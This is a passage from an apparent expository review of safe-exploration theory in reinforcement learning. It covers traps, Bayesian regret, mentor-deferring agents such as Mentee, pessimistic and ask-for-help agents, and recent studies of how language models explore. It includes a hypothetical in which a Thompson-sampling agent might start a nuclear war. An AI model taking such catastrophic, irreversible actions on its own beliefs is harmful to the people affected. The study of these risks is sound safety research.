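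The figure of 50 is also somewhat favorable to Thompson sampling, because the version that Leike proved asymptotically optimal in general environments acts on each sampled environment for a whole effective horizon. If it pulled each wrong lever 459 times before sampling again, it would lose about 22,700 and be ahead only after more than two million steps.

A small change to the machine reverses the long-run ranking. Let the agent spend one step, without reward, reading a plaque that names the good lever, and let $\gamma$ be 0.999. The Bayes-optimal agent reads the plaque, for a value of 0.999, and loses one unit of reward in total. Thompson sampling never reads it, because in every environment it might sample, the best policy is to pull the good lever at once. It therefore still fails about 50 times. Leike and colleagues report this as a general weakness that Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári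 pointed out in 2017. Thompson sampling and optimistic agents avoid actions known to be suboptimal, even when learning from those actions would lose the least reward.

BayesExp has the opposite weakness, since it would also investigate parts of an environment that it already knows to have low reward.

### How much a sublinear bound guarantees

Like asymptotic optimality, sublinear regret doesn't limit how long an agent may take to perform well, and Kosoy's password game shows that excluding traps is not enough to get good guarantees for finite times. The agent types bits into a terminal. If it enters the right password, it gets reward 1 at every step for as long as it likes, and if it makes a mistake, it has to start again. A 20-bit password has about a million possibilities, so trying them in turn takes about ten million steps on average. Every mistake can be undone within a few steps, and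 a short program describes the game. Even so, the game rules out any regret bound that grows more slowly than time and depends only modestly on an environment's complexity and diameter, because both quantities grow only in proportion to the length of the password, while the search time doubles with every added bit.

### Kosoy on learning with traps

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes traps and password games as problems with how researchers usually define guarantees, not with the agent. Kosoy still wants guarantees that hold in each environment, rather than judging agents only by their priors. Her reason is that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we live in only one. She also points out that natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and escape from lions, and their descendants can write code and design rockets. She takes this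 as a hint that intelligent agents have some property that makes them succeed in many different environments.

Her own way of taking limits avoids one weakness of asymptotic optimality. Instead of watching a single agent grow older, she considers agents with discount factors closer and closer to 1 and measures their values from the first step. The quantity of interest is Bayesian regret:

$$\mathrm{BR}_{\gamma}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\big[V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi}_{\nu}\big].$$

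Bayesian regret is lowest for the Bayes-optimal policy, where it equals the value of learning the true environment before acting. A prior is learnable if some choice of policies, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, brings Bayesian regret to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

With the repeatable button and $p = 0.01$, an agent can press once and then take the better action. Its Bayesian regret is about $0.495(1-\gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\gamma \to 1$, so this prior is learnable. So is the prior for the machine with 101 levers, because a patient enough agent finds the good one. With the irreversible button, the lowest Bayesian regret is 0.005 for every $\gamma$. This regret is small only because the agent is nearly sure that it is in B, and at $p = 0.5$ it would be 0.25.

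Kosoy thinks a prior with traps is in general unlearnable, and that the only obvious thing to ask of an agent with such a prior is that it come close to Bayes optimality. There are exceptions, such as a button with an accurate label, where the agent can safely learn what it needs to know before it does anything irreversible. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, coming close to Bayes optimality when there are traps is NP-hard even for a few deterministic hypotheses, so probably no algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. This does not matter for an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, but Kosoy wants a theory that also covers agents that could exist.

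### Should one give up on asymptotic optimality?

In a discussion under her research agenda, Kosoy asks what assumption about the world could deal with two buttons, where one sends the agent to heaven, the other sends it to hell, and refusing to choose also leads to hell. A learnable class cannot contain both arrangements of the buttons. A commenter replies that neither arrangement should be ruled out, and that one should instead give up asymptotic optimality and build something more like AIXI. The commenter thinks asymptotic optimality might suit limited optimization problems, but not decisions about the future of a civilization.

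The commenter imagines an agent that gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. An agent using Thompson sampling would then have a 5 per cent chance of starting a war each time it drew a new environment. If its beliefs didn't change, a war would be more likely than not after 14 draws. Kosoy answers that the agent could first discard or heavily penalize this hypothesis, since its initial, peaceful policy would do badly if the hypothesis were true. The agent would then be favouring hypotheses under which its existing habits are safe. This helps when those habits come from long experience, but favouring such hypotheses cannot make the habits safe.

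Kosoy grants that one could drop regret bounds and ask only for approximate Bayes optimality, but she thinks this would be a mistake. She cites the computational difficulty and doubts it would explain why intelligent agents outcompete creatures that act on instinct. She also worries that Bayesian agents with simple priors can be as paranoid as the dogmatic agent that never presses its button. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to be sure they would not destroy the world, and Kosoy thinks some optimism of this kind is probably part of rationality.

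The commenter replies that evolution tried many priors and kept those that worked, so the success of evolved agents is no coincidence. But the commenter accepts that Bayesianism does not explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe, and that this needs explaining. This seems right, and each side is partly correct. An agent cannot use an explanation of why learning usually works to decide which of the two buttons to press, and if it has to press one, it can do no better than act on its beliefs. The success of past experiments also does not show that the next irreversible one is safe.

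A commenter on the forum post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* proposes the more modest requirement that any reasonable learning algorithm should have vanishing Bayesian regret under some natural prior. This would exclude agents that never learn, but such a prior could leave out traps, so the requirement does not determine how an agent will behave around them.

In 2023 Kosoy listed several ways to make progress on traps. One is to look for efficient algorithms that achieve a fixed fraction of the Bayes-optimal value. Another is to let an agent experiment with computer programs, which is usually harmless even when acting in the outside world is not, and to use what it learns to plan better. In a later master's thesis, Kosoy analyses regret for agents that hold a set of probability distributions instead of one. The thesis studies a kind of bandit problem, in which a bad choice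 loses reward but does not restrict later choices.

Kosoy's proposal for an "expanding safety envelope" deals with irreversible actions more directly. The agent starts with some actions it knows to be safe and explores only those. What it learns may show that further actions are safe, and it can then explore those too. Its performance is compared with that of the best policy that uses only actions it could discover to be safe in this way. In the example of the labelled button, the agent would read the label first and press only if the label showed that it was in A. With a rich prior, however, the agent can at best establish approximately that a new action is safe. It also needs to know some safe actions at the start, which the proposal takes as given.

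## Guarantees relative to a mentor

An agent that explores only what it knows to be safe needs some initial safe actions, which a mentor can supply. A mentor is a person or trusted policy that can choose actions on the agent's behalf. With a mentor, we can also set a more modest standard: the agent should eventually do at least as well as its mentor, rather than as well as anyone could. A robot whose mentor never plugs into the damaged socket can meet this standard without using that socket, so the standard does not force the robot to risk destruction.

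An agent that always hands control to its mentor meets the standard trivially. Cohen and colleagues point out that such an agent can never outperform the mentor, whose time is presumably valuable. They therefore also require that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0, and they construct an agent, Mentee, that satisfies both requirements.

### When Mentee defers

Mentee has a prior over all computable environments and another over possible mentor policies, which must include the mentor's actual policy. When Mentee acts for itself, it takes the Bayes-optimal action under its current beliefs, and this may involve some exploration. For any further exploration, it lets the mentor act and observes the results.

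How likely Mentee is to defer depends on how much it expects to learn. Let $G_m(h)$ be the information that Mentee, after history $h$, expects to gain about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor takes the next $m$ actions. At step $t$, Mentee defers with probability

$$\theta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m\geq 1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_m(h_{<t-k})\Big\},$$

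where the constant $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. The rule is nearly the same as Inq's, with spells of mentorship in place of expeditions. But Inq carries out whichever expedition it expects to be most informative, even a dangerous one. Mentee's forced exploration includes only what the mentor chooses to do.

Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee, assuming that its effective horizon stays bounded and that both priors have finite entropy. If $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ the mentor's, then with probability 1

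$$\theta(h_{<t}) \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big] \ge 0 .$$

So Mentee eventually almost stops deferring, and its value is then at least about as high as the mentor's and possibly higher.

As with Inq, the first result holds because finite entropy limits how much there is to learn. Suppose Mentee gives equal probability to 1,024 combinations of an environment and a mentor policy. Its entropy is then 10 bits, so it can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its lifetime. Take $\eta = 1$ and consider only the term for a single mentored step. Whenever this term exceeds 0.01, Mentee expects a mentored step to yield more than 0.02 bits, and it defers with a probability of more than 0.01. It therefore expects to gain more than 0.0002 bits at each such step, so it can expect at most 50,000 of them. The true combination has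 a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the true average is at most 1,024 times larger, about 51 million. Because this average is finite, the probability of infinitely many such steps is 0. A similar argument covers longer spells.

Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would perform. Like any Bayesian agent, it also comes to predict the results of its own policy accurately. It always chooses a policy with the highest estimated value, so it never rates its own policy below the mentor's. Since both estimates are nearly correct in the long run, its policy cannot remain clearly worse than the mentor's.

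This helps an agent with a dogmatic prior that makes it wait beside the repeatable button in environment A. If its mentor always presses, Mentee eventually sees enough to start pressing too. But if the mentor always waits, Mentee may also wait forever, earning half the available reward, and still meet the standard.

### The grid experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, which gives a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers were as common as traps but at least five moves from the start, and they gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

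The comparison with the three exploring agents mainly shows that they fell into traps and Mentee did not. A single trapped run loses 30 per step, while the other 19 runs together could earn at most about 14 per step from dispensers. The comparison with the mentor is better evidence of learning, because the mentor also avoided the traps. Mentee did better than the mentor by using the dispensers it had found instead of wandering, although it was slow to return to them after the mentor had led it away.

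The experiment covered only one small kind of environment, and the mentor already knew the most important fact about it. The agents also planned only approximately, by sampling possible futures six steps ahead. The experiment hardly tested whether Mentee's own choices are safe. Mentee's prior made each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. With a 1/4 chance of losing 30 per step forever, it had little reason to enter an untested cell on its own. A plain Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior might have avoided the traps too, but Cohen and colleagues did not include one.

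### Safe exploration and unsafe choices

Cohen and colleagues concede that Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety, because it may generalize badly and destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs. If it gives A a probability of 0.6, it presses the irreversible button the first time it acts for itself, as any Bayes-optimal agent with that belief would, even if it is in B and its mentor would never press it.

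Watching the mentor for longer would not have prevented this. Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor's policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it does not treat the mentor's refusal to press the button as a sign of danger. It learns about the environment only from what follows an action, so it learns nothing about the button from seeing the mentor wait.

Mentee still satisfies the theorem after pressing, because the mentor could not get any reward inside the trap either. Plaut and colleagues therefore group such guarantees with asymptotic optimality.

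### Learning from what the mentor avoids

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already proved a guarantee that counts losses from the first step. At each step, her agent either acts or delegates the action to an advisor. The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, which must include the true one. Each hypothesis describes a finite Markov decision process and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best reward attainable in the long run. In every state, it must also have a probability of more than some fixed $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent. An advisor that meets these two conditions may still perform badly.

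The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small threshold. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

This solves the problem in which one action leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The advisor would never take the action that leads to hell, and each action does so under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The advisor picks the right action, and the agent gets reward 1 from then on. The pair of environments was unlearnable before, and a single delegation is enough to make it learnable.

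The irreversible button takes longer. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, the advisor would press with probability 0.1 at each delegation in A and never in B, and the agent drops hypotheses below 1 per cent. When the agent draws A, it would press, but pressing might be a trap, so it delegates. In A, the advisor presses after ten delegations on average. In B, the agent drops A after 44 delegations and waits forever. It can also drop A when A is true, but only if the advisor waits 44 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 per cent.

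Kosoy compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, which may be far better than the advisor's. The normalized regret is the difference between that policy's expected discounted reward and the agent's, scaled to between 0 and 1. It is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows roughly like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. If that horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations rises only about tenfold.

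But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the bound guarantees nothing until $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds a trillion steps, even if an unspecified constant in it is only 1. The agent's settings also have to be chosen in advance for a particular discount factor.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead make the agent more cautious when it acts for itself. Their agent ranks environments by posterior probability and takes them from the top of the list until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its beliefs. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$. The agent then follows the policy whose value is highest in the worst environment of the set:

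$$\pi^{\beta}_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

With $\beta = 0.95$ and a probability of 0.6 for A, the set contains both A and B. Pressing the irreversible button is worth 0 in the worst case and waiting is worth 0.5, so this agent waits where a Bayes-optimal agent would press. But if A has a probability of 0.96, the set contains only A and the agent presses. Pessimism protects an agent only from dangers that it considers likely enough to include in the set. A higher $\beta$ includes more of them, but Cohen and Hutter mention 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

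To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one environment and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates the value that mentor would achieve there. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the button example with $p = 0.6$, the worst-case value is 0.5. If the agent draws environment A and a mentor who presses immediately, the mentor's value is 1, so the agent defers if the margin is below 0.5. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 1/4.

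Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to 0. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy belong to countable classes, and that the true rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. The agent catches up despite its pessimism because all the environments in the set eventually predict the results of its policy correctly. As with Mentee, the guarantee does not count earlier losses.

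Their additional safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Designers first fix a complexity class of events and choose the agent's environment class to suit it. For any event in that class, such as the robot injuring a bystander, they can then set $\beta$ high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, either the event never happens or the mentor causes it first. The designers do not have to know how to define the event formally.

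The protection covers only the first occurrence, so it lapses once the mentor has injured somebody. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and useful events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented harm may well avoid unprecedented successes too. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent's calculations are intractable, but they hope practical approximations will preserve some of its caution.

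### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Bayesian agents of this kind need a prior that includes the truth and a way to calculate with that prior. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead relies on similarity between situations. At each step, the agent sees an input, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of these probabilities for the actions taken over $T$ steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Its regret is the mentor's chance on the same inputs minus its own, and the goal is for regret to go to 0 as $T$ grows. The agent never observes the probabilities, only the mentor's answers.

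The main assumption is that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in similar ones. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe given input $x$ at step $t$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. For some constant $L$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of steps at which an agent asks for help goes to 0, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, a range divided into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss determines which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a risk that averages 1 in 120,000 if $L = 1$. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps can learn the answer for at most 1,000 sections. Elsewhere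 it must guess, and it is wrong about half the time, so its chance of getting through all million steps is only about 2 per cent.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. It gives more weight to candidate policies that match the mentor's answers, and it sometimes asks for help at random. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. Learning makes mistakes rare, while the distance rule limits how much risk each one adds. Up to logarithmic and constant factors, regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, which is slower than $T$.

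In that model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and the paper leaves open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have lasting effects. A year later, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible changes. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and follow separate paths, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. The proof uses the fact that a wrong action can spoil at most the $T$ steps of the agent's life, so if the total risk of such errors shrinks as $T$ grows, the lost reward grows more slowly than $T$.

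The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, apart from logarithmic and constant factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound for a million steps is about 3 per cent of the steps when $n = 1$ and 53 per cent when $n = 10$. With $n = 10$, it would take $10^{44}$ steps for the bound to fall to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent initial data so that it does not have to cover the whole space with questions. The algorithm also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar situation, and no existing method can do that reliably.

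The table compares the agents that try to earn reward as well as stay safe.

| Agent | Assumptions about the world | Assumptions about the mentor | What it eventually achieves | Losses counted from the first step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentee | Computable environment, bounded effective horizon | Policy in a known countable class | Value at least the mentor's | No |
| Delegative agent | One of finitely many finite Markov decision processes | Never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | Nearly optimal value as $\gamma$ approaches 1 | Yes |
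| Pessimistic agent | Environment in a known countable class, positive rewards | Policy in a known countable class | Value at least the mentor's, and probably no unprecedented event of a chosen kind | No |
| Agent that asks when far from familiar states | Markov decision process in which the mentor's advice carries over to similar states | Policy in a known learnable class | Average reward close to the mentor's or better | Yes |

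### How much depends on the mentor

A guarantee relative to a mentor can be very weak if the mentor performs poorly. Suppose a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100,000 steps is about 0.00005, so even an agent certain to cause a catastrophe has a regret no higher than that. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists.

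Cohen and colleagues stress that the mentor's performance is a minimum that Mentee can exceed, as it did in the experiment. They know of no stronger guarantee that holds in all computable environments without dooming the agent to destruction or incapacity. Kosoy's guarantee is stronger, but it applies only to a finite list of hypotheses and requires an advisor who sometimes takes the best action.

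A human mentor may also fail to recognize a danger. Cohen and colleagues agree that mentors who can spot risky actions as they arise should simply block them, which would interfere less with a successful agent. But they think that in complex environments, a mentor may be unable to recognize a dangerous plan and still never carry it out, because the plan is too complicated and unfamiliar to find by accident. Mentee's exploration only requires mentors to act safely themselves, which is less demanding than judging the agent's plans.

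Deferring to a mentor works best in situations the mentor knows. By the time an agent defers, its own actions may have put it in a situation no person has encountered, where the mentor has to guess. Kosoy assumes that the advisor avoids traps in every possible state, including unfamiliar ones. Mentee's theorem doesn't assume this, but its benchmark is whatever the mentor would do in that state, so an agent can follow a mentor's fatal guess and still meet the standard.

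Finally, there may be no mentor to ask. Mentee needs less supervision as its probability of deferring falls, but it may still need its mentor at any step. Liaw and Plaut expect that as more AI systems come into use, it may become impractical to give each one a human supervisor. Their agent has no mentor and can abstain instead. It still cannot safely begin by experimenting, because if the average distance of its inputs from familiar ones is infinite, always committing at the first step can lead to infinite expected regret. Abstaining avoids this, but the agent then learns nothing about what would have happened if it had committed, whereas it could learn from a mentor's answer what to do in similar situations.

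## Judging advanced AI systems by these standards

The theorems about both standards assume agents with unlimited computing power and an endless future. Real AI systems have neither, so the theorems seldom apply to them directly. A finite test also shows little about whether a system meets either standard. Any finite record of deterministic behaviour is consistent with Bayes optimality under some universal prior, and an agent that has ignored a button for a billion steps may still be asymptotically optimal, because it may start to test the button later.

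An evaluator can learn more from narrower tests. One test, loosely based on Bayes optimality, is to state the odds in a small task and check whether the system makes the best choice given those odds. Another, loosely based on asymptotic optimality, is to set a deadline and check whether the system discovers a better option in time. The theorems suggest such tests but do not guarantee that the results will carry over to other tasks. A commenter on the forum post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best, and therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that do not depend on constant factors.

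### Task weights as a prior

Evaluators often run an AI system on a collection of tasks and average the scores. If $s_i(\pi)$ is the score of system $\pi$ on task $i$, between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that task, the result is

$$S(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(\pi).$$

This has the same form as the Legg-Hutter score, but with a finite list of tasks and weights chosen by a person. The choice and weighting of tasks therefore serve as a prior. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on puzzles and 0.3 on tasks with hidden hazards, while another scores 0.7 and 0.8. The first system has the higher overall score if puzzles carry more than about 71 per cent of the weight, and the second does if they carry less.

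In practice too, conclusions can depend on which problems are tested. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier language models choose batches of experiments for seven datasets from five fields, including protein engineering and catalysis. The language models beat the best statistical method on two of the datasets, but no language model configuration decisively beat the statistical methods across all seven. A benchmark of only those two datasets would have supported the opposite conclusion.

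As with two priors, the possible error in a benchmark score depends on how much the benchmark's task weights differ from those of the system's actual work. If a benchmark omits a kind of task that makes up a fifth of the work, its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be off by up to 0.2.

An AI system can also get a high average score despite causing a catastrophe. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the catastrophe counts as a 0 on one of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, it lowers the average by at most 0.001, no more than a wrong answer to a puzzle would.

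### The prior that training creates

Training over many tasks can make an agent behave almost Bayes-optimally without anyone writing down a prior. The developer draws a task at random, lets an agent with memory attempt it for a fixed number of steps, adjusts the agent to increase its reward, and repeats this many times. The agent's average reward over many draws estimates its expected value under a prior that weights each task by how often it is drawn. An agent that maximizes this average is therefore Bayes-optimal for the training distribution. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory behind this method.

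A year later, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two levers. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the tasks were simple enough to calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour. After training, small neural networks with memory were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. They also seemed to store similar information, such as how often each lever had given a reward. Mikulik and colleagues say that the network must be able to represent the optimal policy and that training must converge to it, and they warn that either condition may fail in more complex cases.

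Even when both conditions hold, the agent is optimal only for the frequencies and episode lengths used in training. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the repeatable button in episodes of 20 steps, with undiscounted rewards. Testing the button once is worthwhile if

$$20p + (1-p)\times 19\times 0.5 \;>\; 20\times 0.5,$$

which means that environment A must have a probability of more than about 0.048. If A makes up only 2 per cent of the training episodes, the best policy never presses. If the developer then uses the agent for 1,000 steps at a time, a test would be worthwhile at any $p$ above about 0.001. The trained agent still does not press, because it learned a habit suited to short episodes.

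The argument for Bayes optimality does not cover behavior outside the training distribution. A universal prior gives every computable environment some weight, but a training distribution gives most of them none. If the agent meets a history that none of its training tasks could have produced, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Two networks that behave identically in training may then act completely differently, depending on how they generalize, and neither is more Bayes-optimal than the other. Mikulik and colleagues describe a network trained on 20 steps that still works well for 30, but this is a small extension of a familiar task.

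People who study AIXI disagree about how far these results apply to larger systems. AIXI Labs, a research organization that studies variants of AIXI to make AI safer, believes that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but concedes that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. A commenter on its announcement thinks one could plausibly define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to think that popular training methods produce one. Developers currently train models on text and then reinforce desired behaviour in separate episodes. According to the commenter, they use reward as a signal of what they want, whereas in AIXI's theory reward is the goal itself.

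### How well language models explore

Language models now explore some unfamiliar environments very efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributed the gap between people and AI systems partly to the systems' limited exploration strategies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7 per cent with a standard interface and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher score to claim that the model saturates the benchmark. With the second interface, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

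An evaluator also has to specify which policy the test measures, as the two scores show. In the theory, a policy is whatever turns histories into actions, so the same model with two different interfaces counts as two policies. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Much simpler tasks can also reveal poor exploration when the actions have misleading labels. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had models choose repeatedly among three actions with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They labelled the actions with random strings or with ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", and in some runs they swapped "Highest" and "Lowest". The table gives each model's regret as a share of the maximum possible, averaged over ten runs in which each action always gave the same reward. UCB1 is a standard algorithm that favours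 actions with high or uncertain rewards and does not use the labels.

| System | Random labels | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random labels, two of the three models did about as well as UCB1. When the labels were swapped, Qwen and OLMo kept choosing the worst action, although trying each action once would have revealed the best. The models also explored much more when 100 was subtracted from every reward, which made the averages −25, −50 and −75. This does not change which action is best, but the models seem to have treated negative numbers as a sign that something was wrong.

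Austin and colleagues regard any influence of the labels as a departure from rational behaviour. A defender of Bayes optimality need not agree, since labels are usually informative and an agent may reasonably trust them. Suppose an agent has received 25 from the action labelled "Highest". It is 99 per cent sure that another action pays nothing, and thinks there is a 1 per cent probability that it pays 75. Trying the other action once has an expected loss of 24.75 and an expected gain of 0.5 for each remaining step, so the agent should try it if at least 50 steps remain, but not otherwise. A defender of asymptotic optimality would object that an agent that trusts labels strongly enough may never discover that they are wrong.

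*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) finds a similar lack of persistent exploration when language models choose which of two other agents to rely on. The models often commit early to one agent and keep choosing it, whereas standard algorithms continue to test both.

In their study of experiments, Akke and colleagues examined the models' beliefs as well as their choices. Another language model read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely that model considered each option to be part of the best candidate. A Bayesian agent cannot expect its next observation to raise or lower a belief, because it would already have adjusted the belief to match. The tested models' beliefs moved too much in response to new data, and high beliefs tended to fall. The researchers conclude that the models overreact to data rather than cling to their priors. But an agent that updates perfectly from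 a bad prior can produce the same pattern. If it starts out 99 per cent sure of claims that are true only half the time, evidence will regularly lower its confidence, and an evaluator who knows how often the claims are true can predict this.

The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning, yet they mostly chose experiments close to those they had already seen. On two of three measures, how strongly a model intended to explore was unrelated to how much it explored. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates helped somewhat, and hiding the earlier results restored exploration. The models therefore seem to have intended to explore but had trouble finding informative experiments. This fits with an earlier study, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), which found that models were relatively good at suggesting a few candidates to try from many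 possible actions. They may therefore be more useful as part of a larger system that decides when to explore.

### When training discourages exploration

How a model explores depends partly on what its training rewards. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, then measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each agent had found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent on average, GPT-4.1 49.3 per cent and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 28.5 per cent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, Qwen3-4B found 18.8 per cent.

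One would expect this from the results about training distributions. If an agent can complete its training tasks with what it already knows, extra exploration brings no reward and training removes it. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly attributes agents' poor knowledge of their surroundings mainly to a lack of incentives to explore. When Ye and colleagues mixed episodes that rewarded exploration into Qwen3-4B's training, its average success rate on tasks rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent. Letting it explore before it received the task raised the rate to 79.5 per cent.

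An agent needs to use information as well as find it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions to tasks where agents were likely to find them. In terminal tasks, three models found the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In a simulation of everyday apps, the model gpt-oss-120b almost always saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution, but used the command in only 0.53 per cent of runs.

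One possible explanation is that the models had learned to avoid anything that looked like cheating. But gpt-oss-120b used the solutions to terminal tasks in 37 per cent of runs when it reasoned at length and in only 11 per cent when it reasoned briefly, which suggests that inattention was also a cause. The study also compared narrow training on the app tasks with broader training on terminal tasks. The narrowly trained model solved more app tasks on a single attempt (44.2 versus 34.5 per cent), but fewer when given ten attempts (65.8 versus 69.0 per cent), because its attempts were less varied.

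### Exploring with and without resets

In training, a developer can usually restart the environment after a failure. If a simulated robot drives into a river, it loses the rest of that episode, but the next episode begins with a new robot on dry land. The training process can therefore learn from thousands of fatal mistakes. The problem is recoverable for the training process as a whole, even if each episode contains traps.

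A deployed agent has only one history and cannot undo some of its mistakes, but it may still benefit from mistakes made in training. For example, if a label in the simulation showed whether the irreversible button was safe to press, training could teach the agent to read the label first.

Without such a clue, the agent can learn from training only how often pressing was a good idea. Suppose environment A makes up 60 per cent of the training episodes. The best policy is to press at once, which gives an average reward of 0.6 per step instead of 0.5. A developer who looks at 1,000 simulated episodes sees an improvement, although about 400 of them ended in permanent failure. In deployment there may be only one button, and if the agent presses it in environment B, it gets no reward from then on.

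Short episodes can also make a trap look harmless. For example, a trap might give a reward of 1 for 15 steps and 0 forever after, while the alternative gives 0.5 at every step. In a 20-step episode, the trap is worth 15 and the alternative 10, so training favours the trap. Over 1,000 steps, the trap is still worth 15 but the alternative is worth 500. To teach the agent to avoid the trap, the developer has to use longer episodes or subtract reward for the damage that would come later.

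A high score in resettable tests therefore shows that a system can learn how things work when its failures can be undone, but not whether it would recognize when it should stop exploring. AIXI Labs makes a related criticism of textbook reinforcement learning, which commonly assumes that an agent can recover from anything. It argues that this assumption leaves out the central problem of alignment, which is how an agent generalizes around traps.

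### Limited computation and memory

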